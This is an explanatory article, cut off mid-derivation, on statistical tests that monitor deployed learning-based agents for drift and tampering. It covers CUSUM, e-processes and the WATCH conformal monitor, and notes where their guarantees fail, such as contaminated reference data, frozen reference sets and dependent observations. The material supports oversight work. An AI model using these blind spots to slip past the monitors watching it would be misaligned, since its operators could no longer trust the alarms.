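# Monitoring learning-based autonomous agents with model-free statistical tests for drift and tampering

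## What is a model-free monitor, and what is it meant to notice?

A model-free monitor is a statistical test that compares data from a running autonomous agent with reference data from a period when its operators believe it worked normally. If the two differ by more than chance would readily explain, the monitor raises an alarm. It does not need an accurate model of the agent or the system the agent controls. Researchers have proposed such monitors for agents that learned their behaviour from data, including robots, traffic controllers and software built on language models.

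*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) considers an agent whose behaviour is fixed after training. Such an agent needs monitoring because its performance may still fall, suddenly or slowly, when its surroundings change. Retraining it on the spot may not be possible. A self-driving car, for example, cannot experiment with new ways to drive while carrying a passenger. An early alarm lets the operators switch to manual control, look for the cause, retrain the agent elsewhere or stop it.

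### A warehouse robot as a running example

A robot that carries boxes from shelves to packing stations is an example of a learning-based agent. The *state* of the warehouse at each moment includes the robot's position and charge, and the locations of the boxes and people. The robot receives only an *observation* of that state, through its cameras and wheel sensors. It then takes an *action*, such as turning or changing speed, and a *reward* scores the step, perhaps +10 for a delivered box and −50 for a collision. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here from an order to a delivery or a failure. The robot's *policy* is the rule, learned from data, that it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed.

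The usual mathematical framework is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

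Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

For the robot, the factors describe where it starts, what its sensors report, what it does, how the warehouse responds, and what reward it receives. (After the first step, each state comes from the step before.) A separate mechanism produces each factor, so one can change while the others stay the same.

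### Four kinds of change

For monitoring, it helps to group these mechanisms by where the problem occurs and to separate the robot's orders and instructions from its sensor readings.

| What changes | Drift | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | A new floor coating gives the wheels less grip | None, strictly: an oiled floor is sabotage of the warehouse, not of the robot |
| The sensor data | Dust settles on the camera lens | An intruder sends the robot false positions |
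| The policy itself | A technician compresses the control software to save power, which accidentally alters its choices | An intruder replaces the learned policy |
| The inputs it is given | Orders shift towards heavier boxes before a holiday | Someone forges orders |

The same grouping applies to software agents. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists what can change once a language model is deployed: the prompts, the users, the documents it retrieves, its tools and the model itself. It also lists hostile use as a possibility. These changes often happen without notice. In connected vehicles, according to *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), software releases and shifts in load can alter an agent's inputs and degrade its policy without any explicit sign of failure.

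A model-free monitor is meant to notice changes in the process that generates an agent's data, not ordinary variation in the data. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but the process changes only if the obstacles start to move differently, such as two cells at a time. The process can also change without affecting the data that a monitor compares. Suppose an agent starts on the left side of a room 70 percent of the time, and this falls to 30 percent just as a fault mirrors its camera image. The camera still shows the agent on the left in 70 percent of starts, so a monitor that compares only these first images cannot detect the change before the agent moves.

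A correct alarm does not show whether drift or tampering caused it. Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, describe a wind turbine whose gearbox bearing appears to overheat. If the bearing is hot, it needs maintenance, but if an intruder has falsified the temperature reading, the operator needs to isolate the data channel. On simulations of a wind farm and a chemical plant, their classifier separated physical faults from corrupted measurements fairly well. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 87 to 90 percent of the time. They then took 36 attacks in each simulation, copied the data exactly, and relabelled the copies as innocent faults such as a stuck sensor. Because the data were identical, classifiers could do no better than chance at telling the copies from the attacks. An operator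 needs other evidence, such as maintenance records or security logs, to learn whether an anomaly was deliberate.

### Three senses of "model-free"

"Model-free" here mainly means that the monitor has no model of the controlled system, such as equations or a simulator that predict how wheels, floor and boxes will respond to a command. Greenberg and Mannor's test meets this condition because it treats rewards only as a series of numbers. The process that generates them need not be known, Markov or observable.

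"Model-free" can also mean that the test is nonparametric: it doesn't assume that the data follow a particular family of probability distributions, such as a bell curve for delivery times. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and Póczós, 2014) describes the basic task as deciding from two samples whether their distributions differ, with no assumption about the form of either. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that nonparametric methods still depend on random sampling or randomisation. These conditions can be hard to satisfy or check.

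"Model-free" can also mean that the monitor has no access to the agent's internals. Xie recommends monitoring language models through their visible prompts, responses and feedback, because internal representations differ between models and are often inaccessible.

A model-free monitor may still need a statistical assumption for its guarantees, or access to the agent's internals. Greenberg and Mannor's tests need neither a system model nor the agent's internals, but their proof that one of the tests is the most powerful possible assumes normally distributed rewards. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, detect falsified sensor feedback without a model of the plant, but their method uses the controller's learned estimates of future reward, which an outsider would not have.

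A model-free monitor is different from *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns its policy without first learning to predict how its surroundings respond. The latter term describes how the agent was trained, so an engineer can attach a model-free monitor to an agent that has a predictive model, or build a physical model to check an agent that learned without one. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the agent and the monitor both rely on a model. The robot learns to predict its future observations and rewards, and large prediction errors trigger the alarm.

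### Detectors that predict the next reading

The older, model-based approach relies on prediction errors. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, explain it with a water tank. If the controller opens the intake valve, the water level should rise. If the reported level does not, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor. The detector computes a predicted reading ŷ from past readings and commands, using either physical equations or a model fitted to data. It subtracts this from the actual reading y and raises an alarm when the size of the difference, called the *residual*, reaches a threshold τ: |y − ŷ| ≥ τ.

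If the warehouse robot is commanded to drive at one metre per second for two seconds, a model of its motion predicts two metres of travel. If the position sensor reports 1.6 metres, the residual, or gap between prediction and measurement, is 0.4 metres. A model-free monitor makes no such prediction and can only detect that distances or delivery times are unusual compared with last month's.

A good model can make a detector much more sensitive. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* compares detectors on 34 attacks against a boiler. A detector that predicted each reading from earlier readings and commands found 32 of them, with a median delay of 6 seconds. A check that readings stayed within a fixed range found 21, with a median delay of 51 seconds. An isolation forest, a general-purpose method for finding unusual data points, found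 2. The range check did worst on attacks that left the sensors unmasked, because the boiler's control loops largely compensated for the disturbance and kept the readings in range.

A learned agent often works among people, in traffic or on the open internet, where nobody has equations comparable to the well-understood physics of boilers and tanks. Greenberg and Mannor note that an earlier change detector for decision processes required a Markov process, full observation of the state and known transition probabilities, and that these conditions fail in many real problems. Sometimes the monitor also has too little information to support a model. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that classical tests need the probability of the data before and after a change, while a monitor may have only a trace of rewards.

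Engineers can train a predictor instead, as in the robot study above, but then the monitor is only as good as the predictor. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such predictors are likely to miss disturbances that persist over time but barely affect the step-to-step dynamics. For example, a smudge on a robot's lens causes a run of similar errors rather than random ones.

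### A single test against reference data

Suppose the operators have records of 199 normal episodes and give each a score that is higher the stranger the episode. Delivery time in seconds will do. A new episode arrives. The *null hypothesis* is that nothing has changed, so that the new episode comes from the same distribution as the other 199. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe a test that works with any such score and computes:

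p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + number of reference scores)

If three of the 199 deliveries took as long or longer, p = 4/200 = 0.02. This number is a *p-value*, the probability, if nothing has changed, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Operators who raise an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less have at most a 5 percent chance of a *false alarm* on that test. This is because, if all 200 episodes are independent draws from one distribution, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them, and only the ten highest ranks trigger an alarm.

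The amount of reference data limits how strong the evidence can get. The p-value cannot fall below 0.005 with 199 reference records, or below 0.05 with 19. Operators with only 19 records who tolerate at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm would therefore never get an alarm.

The records must also be clean. Suppose ten of the 199 came from days when a wheel was already failing and deliveries were slow. Thirteen reference scores might then exceed the new one, which would raise p to 0.07, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Bashari and colleagues found this loss of sensitivity across nine datasets. Bad records can also cause extra false alarms if their scores are unusually low. They consider this less common in practice but possible when there is an adversary.

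*Power* is the probability that a test raises an alarm when there is a real change of a given size. Counting failures makes it easy to calculate. Say that 10 percent of deliveries normally fail, independently of one another, and that ten or more failures in a batch of 50 trigger an alarm. With nothing changed, this happens in about 2.5 percent of batches. If the failure rate has doubled to 20 percent, the power is 56 percent, and at a failure rate of 30 percent it is 96 percent. Lowering the threshold to nine failures raises the power against a doubled rate to 69 percent, but more than doubles the false alarms, to 5.8 percent. (These figures are for one batch; repeated checks need further methods, such as the running sum of evidence called CUSUM.)

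How likely an alarm is to be genuine depends on how often real changes occur, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 2 percent chance that the robot is fine. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this kind to be common, even among people with substantial statistical training. If the failure rate doubles in one batch out of a thousand, the ten-failure rule produces, on average, about 24 false alarms and 0.5 true alarms per thousand batches, so roughly one alarm in 45 is genuine.

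A small p-value also doesn't show which assumption failed. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation depends on all the assumptions together. If a crowded aisle delays all the deliveries in one batch, their failures are no longer independent, and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the robot and its usual surroundings have not changed.

### KL divergence

How quickly any test can find a change depends on how much evidence each observation carries. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures this. Let P be the normal distribution of outcomes, with 10 percent failures, and Q the changed one, with 20 percent. A failure is twice as likely under Q as under P, so it contributes ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 to the evidence for a change. A success is slightly less likely under Q and contributes ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. If the change is real, failures make up 20 percent of outcomes, and the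 average is:

D(Q‖P) = 0.2 × 0.693 + 0.8 × (−0.118) ≈ 0.044 nats per delivery

In general, D(Q‖P) is the sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. One nat of evidence means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under Q as under P. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Swapping them generally changes the value, and here D(P‖Q) is about 0.037.

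The data must provide ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence to be 100 times more probable under Q than under P. At 0.044 nats per delivery, that takes roughly 104 deliveries. If the failure rate had risen to 30 percent, each delivery would provide 0.154 nats, and about 30 deliveries would be enough.

### What a test gives up without a model

When P and Q are fully known, a test that adds up this evidence has the most power of any test with the same false-alarm probability. Greenberg and Mannor cite this classical result, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. A model-free monitor usually has samples from P but no description of Q, so its designer has to guess which changes the monitor should be most sensitive to.

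*Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (2011), a survey of tests for whether data fit a given distribution, concludes that in practice no test is the most powerful against every alternative. Ramdas and colleagues divide two-sample tests into those that can detect any difference given enough data and those designed for a specific difference, such as a shift in the average. A monitor of average delivery time may detect a worn wheel that slows every trip but miss a fault that speeds up half the trips and slows the rest.

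Running several tests together can help, depending on how the designer combines them. The connected-vehicle system uses three detectors: one for sustained shifts in the average, one for any change in the distribution of a single quantity, and one for a rise in the number of outliers. It raises an alarm only when all three trigger. This rule should reduce false alarms, but the system may miss a change that scatters readings more widely around the same average, because the detector for shifts in the average might not trigger.

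## How can a monitor check continuously without frequent false alarms?

A 5 percent false-alarm rate may be tolerable if operators run a test once. If they run it on 20 separate batches of deliveries and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. After 100 batches it is 99.4 percent.

Operators might instead recompute one p-value after every delivery, using all the data so far. Successive p-values then share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly. But with the usual tests, the p-value will still eventually fall below 0.05 even if the robot never changes. A z-test on a rolling window of a language model's recent outputs has the same weakness.

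The simplest fix is to divide the 5 percent among the checks, which leaves 0.25 percent for each of 20. But a p-value that small requires at least 399 reference records, and the monitor has only 199. A monitor with no planned end would also have to keep lowering its threshold. And the monitor still tests each batch separately, so ten slightly slow batches in a row count no more than one.

### Page's running sum

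In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method, now known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), that carries evidence over from one observation to the next. Let f₀ be the probability density of normal data and f₁ the density after the change. Each observation x contributes ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], and the running sum W starts at zero and follows the rule:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain why this works in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. Before the change, the average contribution is −D(f₀‖f₁), which is negative, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average is D(f₁‖f₀), which is positive, so W climbs.

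Suppose the warehouse robot's delivery times follow a bell curve with an average of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. Let x = (time − 100)/10, so that x normally has mean 0 and variance 1. The operators want to notice a slowdown to 110 seconds, which moves the mean of x from 0 to 1. The contribution is then:

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

Six deliveries take 103, 88, 109, 114, 108 and 121 seconds. They contribute −0.2, −1.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.6, and W takes the values 0, 0, 0.4, 1.3, 1.6 and 3.2. No single delivery is very unusual, but W is already more than halfway to a threshold of 5.

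After the slowdown, W rises by an average of 0.5 per delivery, so it should reach the threshold in about 5/0.5 = 10 deliveries. A table from JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives an average of 10.4. For the same shift, the table gives 44 readings for the older Shewhart chart. That chart is slower because it uses only the latest reading, and raises an alarm only when that reading is far from the average.

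### Average run length and the limit on speed

The *average run length* is the average number of observations before an alarm if nothing changes. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, describes the usual chart, which keeps two sums, one for increases and one for decreases. JMP's table gives this chart an average run length of 465 for a threshold of 5. A chart with a single sum that tracks only slowdowns raises about half as many false alarms, so its average run length is about 930.

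A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulated a sequence whose mean shifted by 0.1 standard deviations at step 500. CUSUM raised an alarm 60 steps after the change with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at step 112 with a threshold of 1.

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any monitor could be. Lorden measured a monitor by its worst-case delay: the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time, after the worst possible history. For monitors with an average run length of at least γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately:

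ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

The approximation becomes exact, in relative terms, as γ grows, and CUSUM with threshold ln γ attains it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, and Tze Leung Lai extended the bound to dependent observations in 1998 (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*).

If the robot's failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, each delivery supplies 0.044 nats of evidence. With an average run length of 10,000 deliveries, the formula gives a delay of 9.2/0.044, or about 210 deliveries. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 52 deliveries, but the size of the change matters far more. For a shift in the mean of a bell curve, D is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so halving the shift quadruples the delay.

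The formula is rough when γ is small. For the delivery-time example, it gives (ln 930)/0.5, or about 13.7 deliveries, while the actual average is 10.4.

### What CUSUM needs to know

Computing the contribution ℓ(x) requires both f₀ and f₁, but the rule for updating W can use any score whose average is negative before the change and positive after it. With a different score, the delay formula and the optimality results no longer apply, and the threshold needs another justification.

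Engineers choose the size of shift they want to detect and subtract half of it from each standardised reading, which gives x − 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The monitor takes much longer to detect a shift smaller than the one they planned for. With x − 0.5, JMP's table gives an average delay of 38 steps for a shift of half a standard deviation and 139 for a quarter. At a quarter, the average contribution is negative even after the change, so only a chance run of high readings triggers the alarm.

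An error in f₀ is just as damaging. If the robot's true average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the operators' estimate, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 139 steps instead of every 465. An estimate from 16 reference deliveries has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation.

When f₁ is unknown, the designer can use whichever post-change distribution in a chosen family best fits the recent data, or average over the whole family. Neither approach generally keeps the simple update rule, as Xie and colleagues note, so designers often restrict the calculation to a window of recent observations. Both still need f₀. For agents that work in episodes, Greenberg and Mannor avoid specifying f₀ by resampling reference episodes to set the threshold.

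### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

A newer approach controls false alarms without a full description of normal data. It works like a bettor who starts with one coin and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Before each delivery, the bettor splits all the money between "failure" and "success". The odds are set to be fair if 10 percent of deliveries fail, so a correct bet on failure pays back 10 times the stake and a correct bet on success pays back about 1.11 times the stake (1/0.9).

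A bettor who suspects that the failure rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent puts 20 percent of the money on failure and 80 percent on success. A failure then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.889. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. If the failure rate has doubled, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.044 nats per delivery, which is the KL divergence. The multipliers are likelihood ratios, and CUSUM adds up their logarithms.

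The wealth is an example of an *e-process*. Saha and Ramdas (2026) define an e-process in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* as a quantity that is never negative and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is the moment chosen by any rule that uses only the data so far, such as "stop at the first three failures in a row".

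*Ville's inequality* bounds the probability of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability that an e-process ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*). To prove this, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches c, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. The expected wealth on stopping is at least q × c and at most 1, so q is at most 1/c.

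An alarm at 1/α therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most α over a run of any length. Operators can check after every delivery, stop early to save money, or continue because the evidence looks promising. The guarantee still holds because each of these is a stopping time.

With α = 0.01, the alarm comes when the wealth reaches 100. If the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.05 nats per observation, this takes about ln(100)/0.05 ≈ 92 observations. Polson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the average time to an alarm for a likelihood-ratio bet is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate, plus a smaller correction.

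The guarantee says nothing about power. A bettor who never bets keeps one coin forever, which satisfies Ville's inequality and detects nothing.

Saha and Ramdas also describe a bet that needs much less knowledge of normal data. For any score x between 0 and 1 whose normal average is θ, the bettor can multiply the wealth by:

1 + λ(x − θ)

The bettor must choose λ before seeing x, and λ must lie between −1/(1 − θ) and 1/θ so that the wealth cannot become negative. With θ = 0.1 and λ = 1.11, this gives the same multipliers as before, 2 for a failure (x = 1) and 0.889 for a success (x = 0). The bet is also fair for a damage score that can take any value from 0 to 1, because fairness depends only on the normal average, not on the shape of the distribution.

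### One guarantee for the whole run, or one for the average wait

A bettor who starts long before the change loses money until it happens. Betting on a doubled failure rate loses 0.037 nats per delivery while the failure rate is normal, so after 1,000 deliveries the bettor is down 37 nats. Even if the failure rate then doubles, the bettor will need more than 900 deliveries to recover and reach 100 coins. CUSUM avoids this buildup of losses by resetting to zero.

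The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* instead adds a new bettor with one coin at every step and sums the wealth of all of them. If nothing has changed, the expected total after n steps is n coins. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises this idea. An *e-detector* is a running total whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps until then. So if the alarm is raised when the total reaches A, the expected number of steps to a false alarm is at least A. This guarantees the average run length without approximation. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first known monitors with such a proof for many problems in which the form of the distributions is unknown.

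If the normal average is also unknown, Saha and Ramdas compute a total for every candidate value and raise an alarm only when all the totals have reached A. The alarm means that no single unchanging average fits the data well.

With A = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 deliveries is at most 500/10,000, or 5 percent, by Saha and Ramdas's bound. But over a long enough run, false alarms may become almost certain. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 deliveries a day could produce about ten false alarms a day. The average run length can also be misleading by itself, because a monitor that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits 20,000 steps also averages about 10,000.

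To limit the probability of even one false alarm over the whole run, the designer can give the bettors smaller stakes that add up to no more than one coin. Their total wealth is then an e-process, and Ville's inequality applies. However, detection takes longer. If the stakes shrink over time, the bettor who starts at delivery 1,000 gets at most a thousandth of a coin and has to earn at least 6.9 extra nats, which takes about 157 more deliveries at 0.044 nats per delivery. In general, the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

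Saha and Ramdas point out that when the distributions that count as normal aren't known in advance, a monitor can maintain its false-alarm guarantee over an endless run only if it has some chance of never detecting a given change. Its average detection delay is therefore infinite, so they give limits on the delay that hold with high probability instead.

Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a compromise proposed by Lai, which limits the probability of a false alarm in every time window of a given length. For example, operators could allow a 1 percent chance per week. This limit is easier to plan staffing around than an average, and it does not get stricter as the service runs longer. A whole-run guarantee makes more sense for a deployment with a fixed end in which one false alarm would have serious consequences, such as grounding a fleet.

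### Betting on whether the data are exchangeable

Data are *exchangeable* if every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. A *conformal test martingale* tests for exchangeability, so it needs neither f₀ nor the normal average. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for a fair game, in which the expected next value equals the present one.)

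Each new observation receives a p-value from its rank, as in the single test against reference data, but the comparison set is all the observations so far, and chance breaks any ties. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent of one another and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor can then bet that the next p-value will be, say, small. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the wealth by:

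h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Here ε is −1, 0 or 1, and the bettor splits the money across the three values based on past p-values. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The multiplier averages exactly 1 over all p-values between 0 and 1, so the game is fair, and an alarm set at 100 coins has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely. No bet of this form multiplies the stake by more than 1.5, so the alarm needs at least 12 observations.

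The monitor must detect the change fairly soon because each new delivery joins the comparison set. After enough slow deliveries, another slow one no longer ranks as unusual.

### WATCH: tolerating harmless changes in the inputs

A test for exchangeability also raises alarms about harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of software that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alarm serves no purpose if the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, but it is useful if the relation between patients' characteristics and their risk changes, for instance because of a new microbe.

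WATCH adjusts for the change in inputs by reweighting the reference records. Suppose 10 percent of the robot's reference orders were for heavy boxes, which always take longer, and the share has risen to 50 percent. Each heavy reference order then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each light one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A heavy delivery that takes the typical time for a heavy box is slower than about 95 percent of the original records, so its ordinary p-value is about 0.05. Weighting raises it to about 0.25. Across heavy and light deliveries together, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bettor's wealth isn't expected to grow. If heavy deliveries become slower, small p-values become more common and the bettor's wealth grows.

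In practice nobody knows these ratios, so WATCH estimates them:

1. At first, the main martingale uses equal weights, while a second martingale looks only at the inputs.
2. When the second martingale detects a change in the inputs, a classifier starts learning to tell new inputs from old ones. Its output provides the weights.
3. If the main martingale still reaches its threshold, WATCH raises an alarm. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both have detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work.

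Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on neural networks that predicted medical spending, bicycle hire and the properties of superconductors. When the inputs shifted harmlessly, the ordinary martingale raised alarms and WATCH did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm even when the alteration was mild and more than half of the photographs were untouched. WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe alteration tested, with 30 percent of the photographs untouched.

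They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and measured the average delay over 200 repetitions. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracks how often the network's prediction intervals miss the true value. One pair of monitors had a 1 percent limit on false alarms over the whole run, and the other pair had an average run length of 20,000.

| Average delay, in observations | WATCH, whole-run limit | Interval misses, whole-run limit | WATCH, average run length | Interval misses, average run length |
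|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the whole-run guarantee, WATCH was three to nearly five times as fast. Under the weaker guarantee, its advantage was much smaller, and it had none on the bicycle-hire data. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH's ability to ignore harmless shifts added almost no delay here. The whole-run guarantee added 14 to 34 observations to WATCH's delay.

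The 1 percent limit is only approximate for WATCH as the team ran it. To save computation, WATCH freezes its comparison set once it starts adapting, so all later p-values depend on the same records, and any sampling error in them looks like a change. Suppose that, by chance, 55 percent of normal deliveries are slower than the median of 100 frozen records. An error at least this large, in either direction, occurs in about a third of such samples. A bettor who learns of the imbalance gains about 0.005 nats per delivery and reaches 100 coins after roughly 920 deliveries, although nothing has changed. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that, with a frozen set, the guarantee also requires the set to be large enough to match the true distribution. Using fresh reference records for every test would remove the problem, but few operators have enough.

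### When each step depends on the last

The simple versions of these methods assume that observations are independent, or at least exchangeable, but the steps of an agent's run are usually neither. For example, a robot slowed by a pallet in its way will probably still be slow a second later, so the second reading adds little new evidence.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a logging fault records every delivery time twice and CUSUM treats the copies as separate. Every contribution counts double, so a threshold of 5 works like a threshold of 2.5. The average run length falls from about 930 deliveries to about 70.

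The bettor's guarantee fails too. If each delivery outcome counts twice, a failure multiplies the wealth by 4 and a success by 0.79. At the normal failure rate of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.79 = 1.11 instead of 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. After 50 deliveries, the expected wealth is about 194 coins.

A conformal test martingale has a more basic problem. Its null hypothesis is that the readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but the order matters even when everything works. Within one episode, the robot moves from near the shelves to near the packing station, and its battery runs down. An alarm can therefore be statistically correct and still useless. Xie points out that exchangeability is also hard to justify for deployed language models, because of long conversations, retrieved documents and tool use.

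Reweighting does not automatically solve this. Early versions of the WATCH paper included a theorem that the weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. A review of the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 exposed a gap, and Prinster and colleagues published a counterexample with three observations, in which the third depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value is evenly spread on its own, but a bettor who bets on a small third p-value whenever the second is below one half gains an average of 8.3 percent per bet, even though the null hypothesis is true. The corrected theorem allows the next observation to depend on the earlier values but not on their order. WATCH's own tests satisfy this condition because they assume independent records, but a moving robot's positions violate it because the next position depends on the latest one. Prinster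 and colleagues leave the monitoring of AI agents to future work.

Lai's version of CUSUM handles dependence by replacing f₀(x) and f₁(x) with the probability densities of each observation given all earlier ones. The simple update rule generally fails with these densities, so Lai proposed calculating the sum over a sliding window. The densities are rarely available without a model of the agent and its surroundings.

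Betting is somewhat more flexible, because each bet only has to be fair given the past. The bet 1 + λ(x − θ) remains valid for dependent scores if their expected value is always θ, whatever the earlier scores were. The scores of the robot stuck behind the pallet don't meet this condition. Saha and Ramdas also construct e-detectors for a process that switches between two states, where the probability of a switch depends only on the present state. A monitor could use one to track whether the robot is moving or blocked, if this simple model of the robot is accurate.

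Another option is to give each episode a single score, such as its total time or reward. If every episode starts fresh under similar conditions, these scores are close to independent, even when the steps within an episode depend strongly on one another. But detection is much slower, because a change that takes 92 observations to detect now takes 92 whole episodes, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm in the middle of an episode. The scores are also not independent if the same crowded aisle slows several episodes.

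## Can falling rewards reveal that a trained agent's surroundings have changed?

Greenberg and Mannor's monitor treats whole episodes as the independent units without waiting for each one to end. It uses every reward inside an episode, and in most of their experiments it detected changes much sooner than a test on the average reward.

The method is for an agent that engineers train, freeze, test and then put into service. Several times per episode, a monitor checks whether the rewards of the last few episodes are significantly lower than those recorded during the test period. The monitor can detect a change in the surroundings only if the change affects rewards.

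Early detection can make a large difference to performance. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) replays ten-day deployments in which the environment changes before day 4 and a second agent can repair the program that does the task. Average performance was 35 to 37 percent of its original level if the repair agent was never called, and 83 to 86 percent if it was called on the day of the change.

### An episode as a single vector

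The rewards within an episode are not independent, as in the earlier example of the robot behind the pallet. Rewards at different steps also have different distributions. The warehouse robot's reward per second hardly varies on the open floor, but it varies widely near the packing station, where people get in the robot's way.

Greenberg and Mannor measured both effects in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns rewards for running fast. Over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the variance of the reward changed throughout the episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. The strength of the correlation depended on where in the episode the steps fell, so a model based only on the distance between them would not fit.

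Their solution is to treat an episode of T steps as one vector with T coordinates. If every episode starts afresh under the same conditions, the vectors are independent and identically distributed, even though their coordinates are not. The reference episodes provide two estimates:

- the mean vector μ₀, which holds the average reward at each step
- the covariance matrix Σ₀, a T × T table with the variance of each step on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of steps elsewhere

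When the test covers several consecutive episodes, the mean vector μ consists of one copy of μ₀ per episode. The covariance matrix Σ has copies of Σ₀ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because separate episodes are independent. If the latest episode is unfinished, the monitor crops the last copies of μ₀ and Σ₀ to the steps observed so far, so it can run the test in the middle of an episode.

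### The uniform degradation test

Suppose a change lowers every reward by the same amount ε and leaves the covariances as they were. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, the most powerful test compares the likelihood of the data with no change, L₀, to their likelihood after the drop, L₁:

2 ln(L₀/L₁) = 2ε · 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) + ε² · 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

Here X is the column of observed rewards, **1** in the formula's vector products is a column of ones, 1ᵀ is the same column laid out as a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A low value is evidence of a drop. The data affect the result only through a weighted sum of the rewards:

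s = W · X, where W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

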